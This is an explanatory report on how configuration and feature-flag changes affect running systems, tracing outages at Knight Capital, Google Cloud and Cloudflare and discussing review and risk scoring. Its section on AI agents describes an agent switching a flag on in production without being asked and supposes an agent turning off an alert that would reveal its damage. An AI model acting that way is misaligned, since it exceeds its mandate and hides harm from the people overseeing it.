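# Configuration and feature-flag changes by AI agents and how to oversee them

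## How configuration and feature flags change a running system

Configuration is the set of values that a program reads from outside its code, such as limits, addresses, rules and permissions. A feature flag is a named switch that turns a piece of installed code on or off, for everyone or for chosen users. Both let a company change what its software does without writing or installing new code, and on some very large systems the change reaches nearly every machine within seconds. People make these changes by hand or with scripts they have written, and AI agents (language models that act through tools) now make them too.

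### Values outside the code

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* divides a running system into three parts: the software, the data it works with, and the configuration. In an online shop, the code might ask the database for a product's price and give up if no answer comes within a time limit. The configuration sets that limit, along with the database's address, the list of countries the shop ships to, and the number of wrong passwords that locks an account. That last value is a threshold, a number at which a system starts or stops doing something.

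When nobody has set a value, the program uses a default. Defaults matter because most users never change them, and Google warns that a wrong one does a lot of harm. A default can also be calculated rather than fixed. For example, a program might start as many parallel workers as its machine has processor cores.

Because of defaults, the code alone also does not reliably show what a system is doing. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes this problem at the delivery company DoorDash. Once a feature has been released to everyone, the default in the code may differ from the value in production, the live system that customers use. A tool that reads only the code could then silently make the wrong value permanent.

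A feature flag is mechanically very simple. The programmer writes a condition: if the flag is on, run the new checkout page, otherwise run the old one. Both versions sit on the server, and the flag's current value selects between them. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags by what people use them for:

- Release flags hide unfinished features and should last a week or two.
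- Experiment flags show different versions to different groups of users, so that a company can compare the results.
- Permission flags give some customers features that others lack, such as paid extras, and can last for years.
- Operations flags let staff switch off or scale down a feature that is causing trouble.

A kill switch is a long-lived operations flag for quickly turning off a feature that is causing problems. Hodgson gives the example of a product recommendations panel, which uses a lot of computing power and which a shop can do without under heavy load. One online retailer Hodgson advised kept flags so that it could turn off many non-critical features of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale.

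There is no sharp line between feature flags and other settings. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, defines flags as configuration options on an application. Of the 50 DoorDash flags that Chandratre and Datar examined, 41 were on/off switches, six held text and three held whole numbers. DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 a month, so no single engineer can know what all of them do.

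In daily work, people treat all these values differently from code. Code usually changes in small steps, with reviews and tests along the way. Google points out that configuration often lives in an environment that nobody has tested or can test, even though a single option can transform how a system behaves. The size of an edit is therefore a very poor guide to the size of its effect. One bad firewall rule, for example, can lock engineers out of their own machines.

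### From edit to effect

Suppose the shop wants to show an estimated delivery date on every product page. This requires new code, which the shop puts behind a flag.

Google Cloud has published a detailed account of how it makes code changes. A major change starts with a design document, which senior experts must approve before work begins. The programmer then writes the code and its tests, and automated checks run as they work. A colleague who knows that part of the system reads the diff, which shows what the change adds, removes or alters, and often asks for revisions. After approval, the tests run again before the change enters the shared code.

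The next step is the build, which turns source code into a program that machines can run. Amazon follows a similar order. InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS* describes a typical pipeline with four phases: source, build, test and production. At Google Cloud, the larger tests run after the code is in the shared repository, some of them in test environments as big as a whole physical site. The new version then goes out in waves, starting with a few copies of the service, while software compares their health with that of the copies still on the old version. The rollout alone typically takes one week. A small company might finish a shorter version of this process in an afternoon, but the steps come in much the same order.

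At the end of all this the delivery-date code is on every server and no customer has seen it, because the flag is off.

To turn on a flag, a product manager moves a switch on the flag service's web page and presses save. The service writes the new value to a central store. Hodgson describes stores such as etcd and Consul, which automatically notify every connected machine when a value changes. Each server picks up the new value, and the next time a customer opens a product page, the code follows the other branch. The change requires no new build or installation and, in the simplest set-up, no review. The tests ran days earlier, possibly with the flag off, which is why Hodgson advises teams to test both positions.

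At large companies, configuration changes can spread within seconds. Cloudflare runs a network that stands in front of many other companies' websites, and its customers can also change settings on it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new security rule or address record reaches 90% of the network's servers within seconds. Meta's main configuration system, Configerator, delivers updates to more than a million servers in seconds, according to a Meta engineer in @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. Over 99% of Meta's thousands of services use Configerator, and at peak times people and automation together submit several sets of changes every second.

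A global push sends a change to every machine at once. Until late 2025, Cloudflare released configuration changes this way, while new software had to pass several gates, going first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers. Two outages within three weeks persuaded Cloudflare that this was a serious gap, and by May 2026 it had moved most of its internal configuration changes to gradual release.

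So organisations choose whether to use the short route. Google Cloud states that it applies the same careful rollout to configuration and access lists as to programs. Hodgson recommends keeping flag values in the same version-controlled files as the code where the flag's purpose allows, so that a changed value goes through the same tests and deployment as any other edit. This makes flags slower to change but gives the team a much better record of what it did.

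### Why companies want the speed

Faults are the most obvious reason to use a flag. If the delivery-date feature starts crashing product pages, the shop can switch it off and leave the rest of the new software in place. Without a flag, engineers would have to roll back every server to the earlier version, which may lack other repairs that customers need. Engineers at Meta also rely on configuration to contain incidents. According to the @Scale article, banning all configuration changes would certainly end the problems they trigger, but it would also remove a tool for fixing problems.

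Attackers are another reason to change a running system quickly. Cloudflare keeps updating the models it uses to distinguish bots from human visitors because the operators of hostile bots keep adapting to them. In December 2025 it was also hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular framework for building web pages. Waiting a week for a normal software rollout would have left those customers open to attack.

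Experiments use flags, but changes to those flags rarely need to take effect within seconds. A shop that wants to know whether a new button wording sells more must show each version to a stable group of customers for hours or weeks. Hodgson notes that changing an experiment's parameters halfway through would probably spoil the statistics. Changes to release flags can also usually wait for the next ordinary deployment.

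Emergencies are therefore the main reason to push a change everywhere at once. Cloudflare reached much the same view after its outages, writing that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". But emergencies are also when people check changes least. Google observes that engineers often change configuration under significant pressure, and one of Cloudflare's two outages began with the urgent React work.

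### How an AI agent reaches a setting

An agent can change a setting only through a tool that a person or company has connected to it. Three routes are common, and a single agent may use all of them.

The oldest route for a configuration change is the repository, the version-controlled store where a team keeps its files. The agent edits a configuration file and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit, and the change goes through whatever review and tests the team has set up. This is already common. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) collected 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure configuration, the files that describe a company's servers, networks and access rights. After removing conventional automation bots from the pull requests that seemed to come from people, it found that 12.3% of the remainder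 carried traces of an AI agent, and that this share grew from January 2025 to May 2026. Many of these agents worked under a developer's own account, so a reviewer who looked only at the name on the pull request would have taken it for a colleague's work.

On the second route, the agent runs commands. An engineer who has logged in to a cloud provider usually has a stored credential on the computer, and an agent running commands on that computer can use it. The agent can then change anything the engineer can, unless someone has restricted it. These changes don't require a pull request, and the provider's log may well show only the engineer's name.

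The third route is a direct connection to a flag service. Many services offer one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The service publishes a list of operations, such as "create a flag" or "update a flag", each with a plain-language description. The model reads the descriptions, picks an operation and fills in the details, and the connecting software sends the request to the service.

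A tutorial by the flag service ConfigCat shows that a short request can be enough to change production. The user asks the agent to turn on a new flag without naming an environment (a particular copy of the system), and the agent turns it on in both test and production. The agent's connection to ConfigCat has the same permissions as the credential the user gave it. ConfigCat asks the user to allow each call and lets them read the exact request first, so a careful user could have caught the production change in this example, but a hurried one would have approved it.

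Other services set different limits on what an agent can change. LaunchDarkly's sample requests include turning a flag on in all environments and restricting a feature to users in Canada. Optimizely warns that creating or updating flags through its connection modifies live data. The flag-updating tool in Datadog's *Feature Flags MCP Server* cannot modify flags in production.

Some connections give agents access to more than flags. LaunchDarkly also lets an agent raise the threshold at which an alert fires, or turn the alert off. It labels the tool that edits an alert "destructive", but not the tool that turns one off. An agent with access to both flags and alerts could change a flag and then turn off the alert that would have revealed the damage, perhaps just to quiet a noisy channel.

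DoorDash's system for removing old flags from code is fairly cautious. Chandratre and Datar describe an agent that gets its assignments through a command-line tool, looks up each flag's live value through MCP, and then edits the repository. An engineer confirms the value before the agent starts editing, and the result is a pull request. Of the 50 removals they studied, 45 produced a usable pull request. AWS describes a design with less human involvement, in which an agent runs product experiments on a schedule and pauses for input only if something fails. Part of that system writes code behind LaunchDarkly flags and opens pull requests without anyone working in an editor.

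### Two invented settings

Two settings of an online shop show how differently a bad value can behave. Both are invented, along with all their numbers.

Setting A is a database timeout, the longest time the shop's software will wait for the database before returning an error. Someone cuts it from 2,000 milliseconds to 200 by deleting one zero, perhaps to make slow pages fail faster. The site serves 1,000 requests a second, and 30% of them need a database answer that takes between 200 and 2,000 milliseconds. Once the new value loads, 300 requests fail every second, or 18,000 a minute, even though the database is working as well as before. Anyone watching the error rate sees it jump, and restoring the old value stops these failures about as quickly as they began.

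Setting B is a fraud-score threshold. A model scores each order from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning fraud is more likely, and the shop blocks every order that reaches the threshold. Someone raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, so orders that score between those two numbers now go through. The change causes no failed requests or slow pages, and sales may rise a little because the shop turns fewer customers away. The losses appear about 30 days later, when cardholders notice purchases they never made and their banks take the money back from the shop. By then the shop, which takes 100,000 orders a day, has checked 3 million orders against the new threshold. Restoring 0.80 takes seconds, but losses on orders that have already shipped keep arriving for about another month.

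## Four outages traced from the change to the damage

Large real outages often have less obvious causes than the bad numbers somebody chose in the two invented shop settings. At Knight Capital in 2012, at Google Cloud in June 2025 and twice at Cloudflare later that year, the edit looked harmless or too minor to study closely. The damage came from a latent defect, a fault already in the code that does nothing until a particular setting or load triggers it. All four incidents have detailed public accounts, one written by a regulator (Knight's) and three taken from postmortems, in which an organisation describes an incident, its causes and the repairs it plans.

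### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the router's failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

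This code, called Power Peg, stayed on the servers after 2003. It had a counter that added up the shares traded so that the router would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. That left Power Peg without a working counter, so it would keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran. Nobody discovered the fault because Power Peg was no longer in use.

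An order marked with a certain flag would start Power Peg. In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would open on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag to turn on the new code. A server that didn't have the new code would still start Power Peg when it received a flagged order.

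Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and one technician missed the last of the eight. No colleague checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The exchange's programme had not opened yet, so presumably no flagged orders arrived during this staged rollout to expose the mistake, and the missed server behaved as it always had.

The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending to staff at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

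When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth traded without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position build up in an account whose holdings included trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring tool depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

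While the router kept trading, engineers searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, an understandable step because it was the latest change. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so after the rollback flagged orders triggered it on all eight servers instead of one.

Stopping the router took about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty the following year.

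According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an incident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking what else could send out bad orders.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

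Requests to Google Cloud's services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that customers have permission and are within their quota, a cap on usage. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied every rule change to all regions almost instantly.

Ventrata, a company whose checkouts the outage disrupted, included Google's full incident report in its customer notice, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region. The part that later failed would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the code reached every region without that part ever running. If a policy contained a blank field, the code would try to use a value that did not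 exist, and the whole program would crash because it had no handling for that error.

Such a policy arrived at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. It reached every region within seconds, and in each one Service Control read it, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google's report describes the blank fields as unintended but does not identify who or what made the change. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* summarises an earlier Google analysis that blamed an "invalid automated quota update", so it is possible that no person entered or saw the blank fields.

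Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code came with what Google calls a red button, a kill switch for the extra checks. The button was ready about 25 minutes after the start, and within 40 minutes engineers had applied it everywhere. Regions then began to recover, the smaller ones first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, which extended the outage there to as much as 2 hours and 40 minutes. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a log kept by an outage tracker, lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

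Many requests to Google Cloud, Google's office software and its security products returned errors in the meantime. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, machines that were already running mostly kept working, but customers had trouble inspecting, expanding or repairing their systems. ordep's *One Bad Configuration, One Global Outage* reports that a Cloudflare storage service that relied on Google Cloud also failed, which disrupted other websites. Google's status page was down too, so its first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some later accounts get the date wrong. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, for example, places the outage on a weekend, but 12 June 2025 was a Thursday.

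Google named two weaknesses in the new code, missing error handling and no feature flag. A flag would have kept the extra checks off until engineers turned them on, first for internal projects and then region by region. Google wrote that using a flag would have caught the problem in staging, before it reached customers.

That is plausible, but it depends on timing. If engineers had finished turning on the flag before anyone added a policy with blank fields, the crash would have been just as widespread. Still, a flag that is off by default gives engineers a chance to find a fault while the code is running for only a small group. The red button left the code on until they had a reason to turn it off. Google has since decided to put all changes to its critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

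### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that calculates the score needs a list of traits to examine, which Cloudflare calls features. In November 2025, a database query rebuilt this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent the resulting file straight to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed some database permissions. Users could already reach certain underlying tables indirectly, and the change made that access explicit so that Cloudflare could apply limits to individual accounts. This was sensible security work with no obvious connection to bots. But the query that built the feature file selected all of a table's columns by table name, without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which more than doubled the list.

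The software on Cloudflare's servers set aside memory for up to 200 features and was using about 60. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), reports that the bad file contained more than 200. Doubling the usual number would have given about 120, and the post does not explain the difference. The newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed when it loaded the oversized file. It had no code to reject the file and keep using the previous one, so visitors to many websites saw an error page.

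An older version, which some customers were still using, kept serving pages but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. The same bad file therefore caused an obvious failure, like the shortened database timeout in the invented shop, and one that was harder to notice, like the fraud threshold.

Cloudflare's engineers at first reasonably suspected an attack, because the network kept failing and recovering. They were introducing the permission change gradually across the database cluster, so each five-minute rebuild of the file might run on a part that had the change or on one that did not. A bad file made the network fail, and it recovered when a good file followed. Prince calls this very unusual behaviour for an internal error. A faulty release doesn't normally repair itself after five minutes, but hostile traffic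 can come and go, and the internet had recently seen a series of very large attacks of that kind.

Then Cloudflare's status page went down, although it runs on other companies' equipment. This was a coincidence, but it looked to some engineers like an attack on both targets. The failures became constant only when every part of the database cluster had the new permissions. The staged rollout of those permissions had made the fault harder to diagnose, because its results fed into a global push.

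Customers' first errors appeared at 11:28 according to Prince's timeline, though the text of the same post gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later. They looked first at a storage service that seemed to be slow, and it took them more than two hours, until 13:37, to become confident that the bot file was responsible. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and finished testing an old one. A good file was in place worldwide about six minutes later, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, but the last services did not recover until 17:06.

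Prince described this as Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, and the only one in that time to stop most of its core traffic.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was working to protect its customers from the newly discovered weakness in React. Its firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory to check for attacks, and engineers were raising the maximum from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool and Cloudflare did not need it at the time, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

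Cloudflare's engineers turned off the tool with the company's kill switch for firewall rules, following the standard procedure. The kill switch had worked in earlier incidents. But it took its instructions from Cloudflare's global configuration system, so turning off the tool pushed a change globally.

Most firewall rules take a simple action, such as blocking or recording a request. The testing tool relied on an "execute" rule, which makes the software run a further set of rules. Nobody had used the kill switch on an "execute" rule before. The software correctly skipped the further rules, but a later line of code tried to store their results in a record that did not exist, and the server returned an error instead of the web page. According to Cloudflare (2025), this simple programming mistake had gone unnoticed for many years. The newer version of its software, written in a stricter programming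 language, did not contain the mistake.

The change went live at 08:47 UTC and was everywhere by 08:48. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50, after automated alerts. Engineers began to reverse the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12. Of the 25 minutes, 21 passed between declaring the incident and starting the reversal. Cloudflare writes that it identified the problem shortly after making the change, but does not explain what happened during the rest of that time.

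The December outage affected websites that were still on the older software and also used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. In the same post, Cloudflare also says that both outages caused errors for nearly all of its customers. That is hard to reconcile with 28%, but the percentage is probably more reliable because Cloudflare gives it together with the exact conditions that put a website at risk.

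Cloudflare already knew that global pushes were dangerous. After the November outage, it told customers that it would change how updates spread. It believed the new safeguards would have helped in December, but it had not finished building them. The repairs Prince listed in November also included adding more global kill switches, even though such switches take effect everywhere at once.

### Ordinary edits and dormant faults

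| Outage | Age of the hidden fault | Spread of the change | First sign of trouble | Time until the main harm ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 7 years | One server, then all eight after the rollback | Emails 89 minutes before trading began | About 45 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Two weeks | Every region within seconds | Engineers at work within 2 minutes | Recovery began by about 40 minutes and took up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
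| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Unknown | A new file for the whole network every five minutes | Automated test 3 minutes after the first errors | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | "Many years" | Whole network within about a minute | Incident declared after 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

Three of the four edits were reasonable in themselves. Knight wanted flagged orders to use the new programme. Cloudflare, in two separate edits, wanted to make database permissions clearer and to turn off a testing tool that couldn't handle the new limit. Google's blank fields were a mistake, but its systems accepted and copied them. In every case, the code that failed was somewhere other than where the edit was made.

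Knight fits this pattern least well, because it made no global push. Its fault began on a single server but still caused very large financial losses, because a trading router can place millions of orders in 45 minutes. Counting only the affected servers would therefore understate the blast radius (the share of users, machines or customers that a bad change can harm).

Knight and Google had both installed their new code in stages, over days. This did not help, because the dangerous code did not run until later, when flagged orders at Knight and a new policy at Google triggered it. A staged rollout can only test the code that runs during the rollout, so a program that has run on every server for weeks without trouble may still contain code that has never run in production.

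Recovery caused further problems. Knight's rollback spread the fault, and Google's programs overloaded their database as they restarted. When Cloudflare restored its bot file in November, a backlog of login attempts slowed its customer dashboard for most of the following hour.

Flags and kill switches helped in some of these incidents and did harm in others. A reused flag activated Knight's old code on a server that lacked the new code, and a kill switch triggered Cloudflare's December outage when it was applied to an "execute" rule. Nobody had tried either combination before. At Google, a kill switch ended the crashes, and a flag might have confined them to Google's own projects.

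Similar outages happened before and after these. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud services. One describes a configuration change at Google that delayed Gmail messages around the world in April 2022. Engineers reversed the change, service returned within 65 minutes, and Google promised to release future changes in stages instead of globally. Three years later another part of Google had the Service Control outage, so companies seem to adopt staged releases one system at a time.

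On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini AI models depend on. Certain requests then caused the filter to run code that reduced its capacity (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers who used Gemini through Google's cloud platform received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, mainly in the United States and on the global connection. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they rolled back the change and added capacity.

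### How many incidents involve configuration

Companies write their longest accounts about their worst outages, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often configuration causes outages. A few studies have counted these outages, each using a slightly different definition of "configuration".

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, the oldest count and one of the largest, uses a sample of thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Configuration changes triggered 31% of the outages, and new software versions triggered 37%. No other trigger reached 10%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

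A trigger is the event that sets off an outage. Google also sorted its outages by root cause. Software was the most common, at 41%, and configuration was not in the top five. Both results can be correct. In Cloudflare's December outage, the trigger was a configuration change and the root cause was a programming mistake. Studies that record only root causes will therefore tend to attribute a smaller share of outages to configuration.

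*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures, based on high-severity incidents in Microsoft's AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. The researchers attributed 24.5% of the incidents to configuration, 27.2% to infrastructure and 21.5% to bugs in code. Company policy prevented them from publishing the number of incidents, which makes the percentages hard to judge.

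The study defines configuration broadly. Wrong settings, usually the result of human error, accounted for 13.1% of all incidents. Another 6.4% followed updates that made one component incompatible with another. The remaining 5.0% involved settings that were missing, disabled or too restrictive. Some of these incidents can happen without anyone changing a setting, such as when traffic surges past a fixed limit that had worked well until then.

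Engineers also often resolved incidents by changing configuration. Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended 13.0% of the incidents by adjusting configuration and another 6.3% by rolling back a configuration change, but only 7.6% by fixing code. This supports the argument that companies need a quick way to change settings in an emergency.

In a larger set of incidents of all severities, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of those in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. This is partly because a model can return a poor answer without producing an error. A bad setting in an AI service may therefore be more likely to cause a failure that monitors miss.

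Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied a narrower part of Microsoft, the systems that run language models for customers. They classified 25 of 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025, or 16%, as "model configuration failures". Most of these involved missing or wrong headers, the lines of information that accompany a request. But they counted about eight more incidents, caused by badly configured deployment templates, as infrastructure failures. Including those would raise configuration's share to roughly 21%. When an incident had several causes, the researchers used the one mentioned first in its summary, so the exact split depends partly on how engineers wrote the summaries.

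The term "configuration" can even cover an outage on a day when nobody edited a setting. On 20 October 2026 an underground cable failed outside a Google data centre in the UK while one of the site's two main power feeds was off for repairs. The backup generators did not start. Google Cloud traced this to a design flaw and a misconfigured controller, which detected voltage on the disconnected feed and treated it as a working supply. The disruption lasted more than six hours. One study might classify the outage under configuration and another under power.

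Configuration errors seem to matter most in outages that cover a wide area. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) sorted outage reports that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020, and found that configuration errors were the most common cause. They led by the widest margin in outages that affected several regions, while overload and failing machines were also leading causes within single regions. This makes sense, because a configuration change can spread everywhere, while a broken machine affects one building. But the companies gave no cause for 122 events, nearly 46% of the total, so the ranking is based on fewer than 150 events.

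More recent survey evidence from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, points in the same direction. According to a longform.social summary of its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), networking and connectivity problems were the most common cause of IT service outages, at 23%. Failures of configuration and change management were the most common cause of network outages.

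Configuration probably plays a part in between a sixth and a third of serious incidents at large cloud companies. The lower percentages in the newer studies don't show improvement, because Google counted triggers across the whole company, while the Microsoft researchers counted root causes in a few AI services.

The studies also can't show whether a configuration change is riskier than a code change, because they don't report how many changes of each kind went well. Meta makes so many configuration changes that the chance of any one causing an outage must be tiny. None of these breakdowns separates changes made by people from changes made by automation, so they provide no baseline for comparison with an AI agent.

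## Why reviewers miss dangerous configuration changes

At most large software companies, a colleague reads a change before it goes live. This works fairly well for code, because the reviewer can see the lines that will run. Some configuration changes produce no diff. When there is one, it usually shows only the setting's name and its old and new values, while the code that acts on the value is in another file.

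### What the diff leaves out

In Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, the edit was correct and the mistake was in old code elsewhere. To catch it beforehand, a reviewer would have had to find the firewall code that handles disabled rules and check what it does when a result is missing. Few people would do that for a routine edit.

A common working habit makes dangerous configuration changes easier to miss. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports that engineers at Facebook (now Meta) often put new code behind flags, so the code first ran for customers when someone edited the configuration. Anyone who approved that edit was in effect also approving the code, which they had probably not read.

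A diff also doesn't show which values are safe, and often nobody has written this down. The person who picked a limit years ago may have found it by trial and error and since left the company. *Diffy* (Kakarla, Yan and Beckett, 2024) presents one remedy, a tool that learns common patterns from existing configurations and flags likely mistakes. This gives a reviewer something to compare a new value with, but a common value is not always safe. If every server has the same bad limit, a tool like this will learn that the limit is normal.

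Settings that control how a program handles failures are especially hard to judge. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* that programs can start without these settings, so many systems don't check them at startup. A wrong address for a backup server, for example, could go unnoticed for months because everything would work until the main server failed. Until then, the reviewer who approved the address would have no reason to doubt that decision.

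### Changes with no diff to read

When a product manager turns on a flag on a flag service's web page, there may be no diff and no second person to check the change. The service may record the old and new values, but a record made afterwards can't stop the change. A web page can still allow for review. Facebook built one for simple settings that writes the configuration code for the user, according to BestHub's translated summary of the 2015 paper. A reviewer can then read that code like any other edit.

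Generated configuration files are harder to review. At Facebook, engineers wrote short programs that produced the configuration files, and several teams could share a module, such as one that held a port number. When somebody edited the module, Facebook's Configerator tool automatically rebuilt every file that depended on it and saved the new versions. A reviewer who read only the module saw a one-line change, but the generated files might have contained hundreds of nearly identical lines, which hardly anyone reads to the end.

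A generated file can change even when nobody has edited its source. In November 2025, a change to database permissions altered Cloudflare's bot file this way. A reviewer of the permissions change had no reason to think about bots, and could have caught the problem only by tracing every query that used the database.

Automated changes were common long before AI agents. Continuous Delivery 2.0's translated article *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)* reports that automation made 39% of all submissions to Configerator. *Facebook Configuration Management*, also from Continuous Delivery 2.0, puts the share at 89% for raw configuration files, which are those not generated from code.

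### Small edits and risk scores

According to Continuous Delivery 2.0's summary of the paper's figures, about half of Facebook's configuration updates changed only one or two lines, and 8.7% changed more than 100. These numbers are more than a decade old and come from one company. But if half of all edits are tiny and nearly all of them are harmless, a reviewer can't use size to pick out the dangerous ones.

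Review tools often treat size as a warning sign. Meta gives each diff a risk score that predicts how likely it is to cause an outage. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the screen developers see, which warns them when a diff is longer than about 80% of others and recommends "incremental smaller changes". *DRS-OSS* (2025) reports that earlier public tools also relied on size, the number of files touched and how widely the edits were scattered. The advice makes sense for code because a short diff is easier to read, but a one-line edit to a database timeout gets almost the lowest possible score on a measure of size.

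Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested how well the size of a code change predicts whether it will cause an incident. They trained models to identify the 149 changes that had caused incidents among 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video. They graded each model with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky changes the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model given only the amount of change, such as lines added and deleted, scored 0.565. One given only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.809. Removing the size measures from the full model made almost no difference.

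The size of a change is a weak guide even for code. Structure is a better signal for code, but a number in a configuration file has no structure to measure. The Prime Video study covered three programming languages and no configuration files.

Risk scores have improved. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's basic model caught 27.9% of the changes behind severe incidents when it held back the riskiest 10% of diffs. Liu and colleagues report over 40% for a newer score based on a language model. But outages are so rare that even a good score produces mostly false alarms. At Meta, about 20 diffs in 10,000 cause an outage. If Meta holds back the riskiest 1,000 of those 10,000, it catches eight or nine of the 20, and about 99% of the diffs it holds back are harmless. Developers who see these warnings every week will soon expect them to be wrong.

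Liu and colleagues also tried to show developers where to look by highlighting the two blocks of a diff that their model gave the most weight. In 54% of cases, the highlighted blocks covered the lines that experts had blamed for an outage, and on average they contained only 26% of the changed lines. This is useful for a long diff, but it can't help much with a one-line diff, and it can't highlight code outside the diff.

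Another approach is to ask a language model directly whether a change is risky. When Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few labelled examples, it caught 78% of the risky changes at Prime Video, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. That model dates from 2025, and current ones may well do better, especially if they can look at the code that uses a setting.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

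A run of successful changes can also make reviewers less careful, and the rules at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, called for less scrutiny after such a run. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million Rogers customers lost mobile and fixed-line service, most of them for nearly 24 hours. Many could not call 9-1-1, the emergency number, and the outage also disrupted electronic payments. The telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned a technical review from Xona Partners and published a redacted version, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

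Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading its core network when staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the outer parts of the network to the core. They wanted to clean up the configuration files, and the filter dealt with some old addresses, so deleting it probably looked like tidying.

But these routers' standard configuration allowed them to pass the internet's enormous list of routes between networks into Rogers' internal network. The filter had been blocking those routes. Once it was gone, the distribution routers sent the core routers more routes than they could process, and the core began to fail within two minutes. A limit on the number of routes each core router would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one.

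Rogers rated the first change "High" and later ones "Medium". The review confirms that it rated the change that deleted the filter "Low" because its algorithm counted the success of earlier phases in a change's favour. The low rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or examine it more closely. Xona Partners found the low rating out of line with normal industry practice, which treats changes to routing filters as high risk.

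Five successful phases are very weak evidence of safety. If each phase had carried a one-in-ten chance of a national outage, a risk no company would knowingly accept, all five would still have gone well 59% of the time. The earlier phases also made different edits, so their success was little evidence that deleting a filter would be safe.

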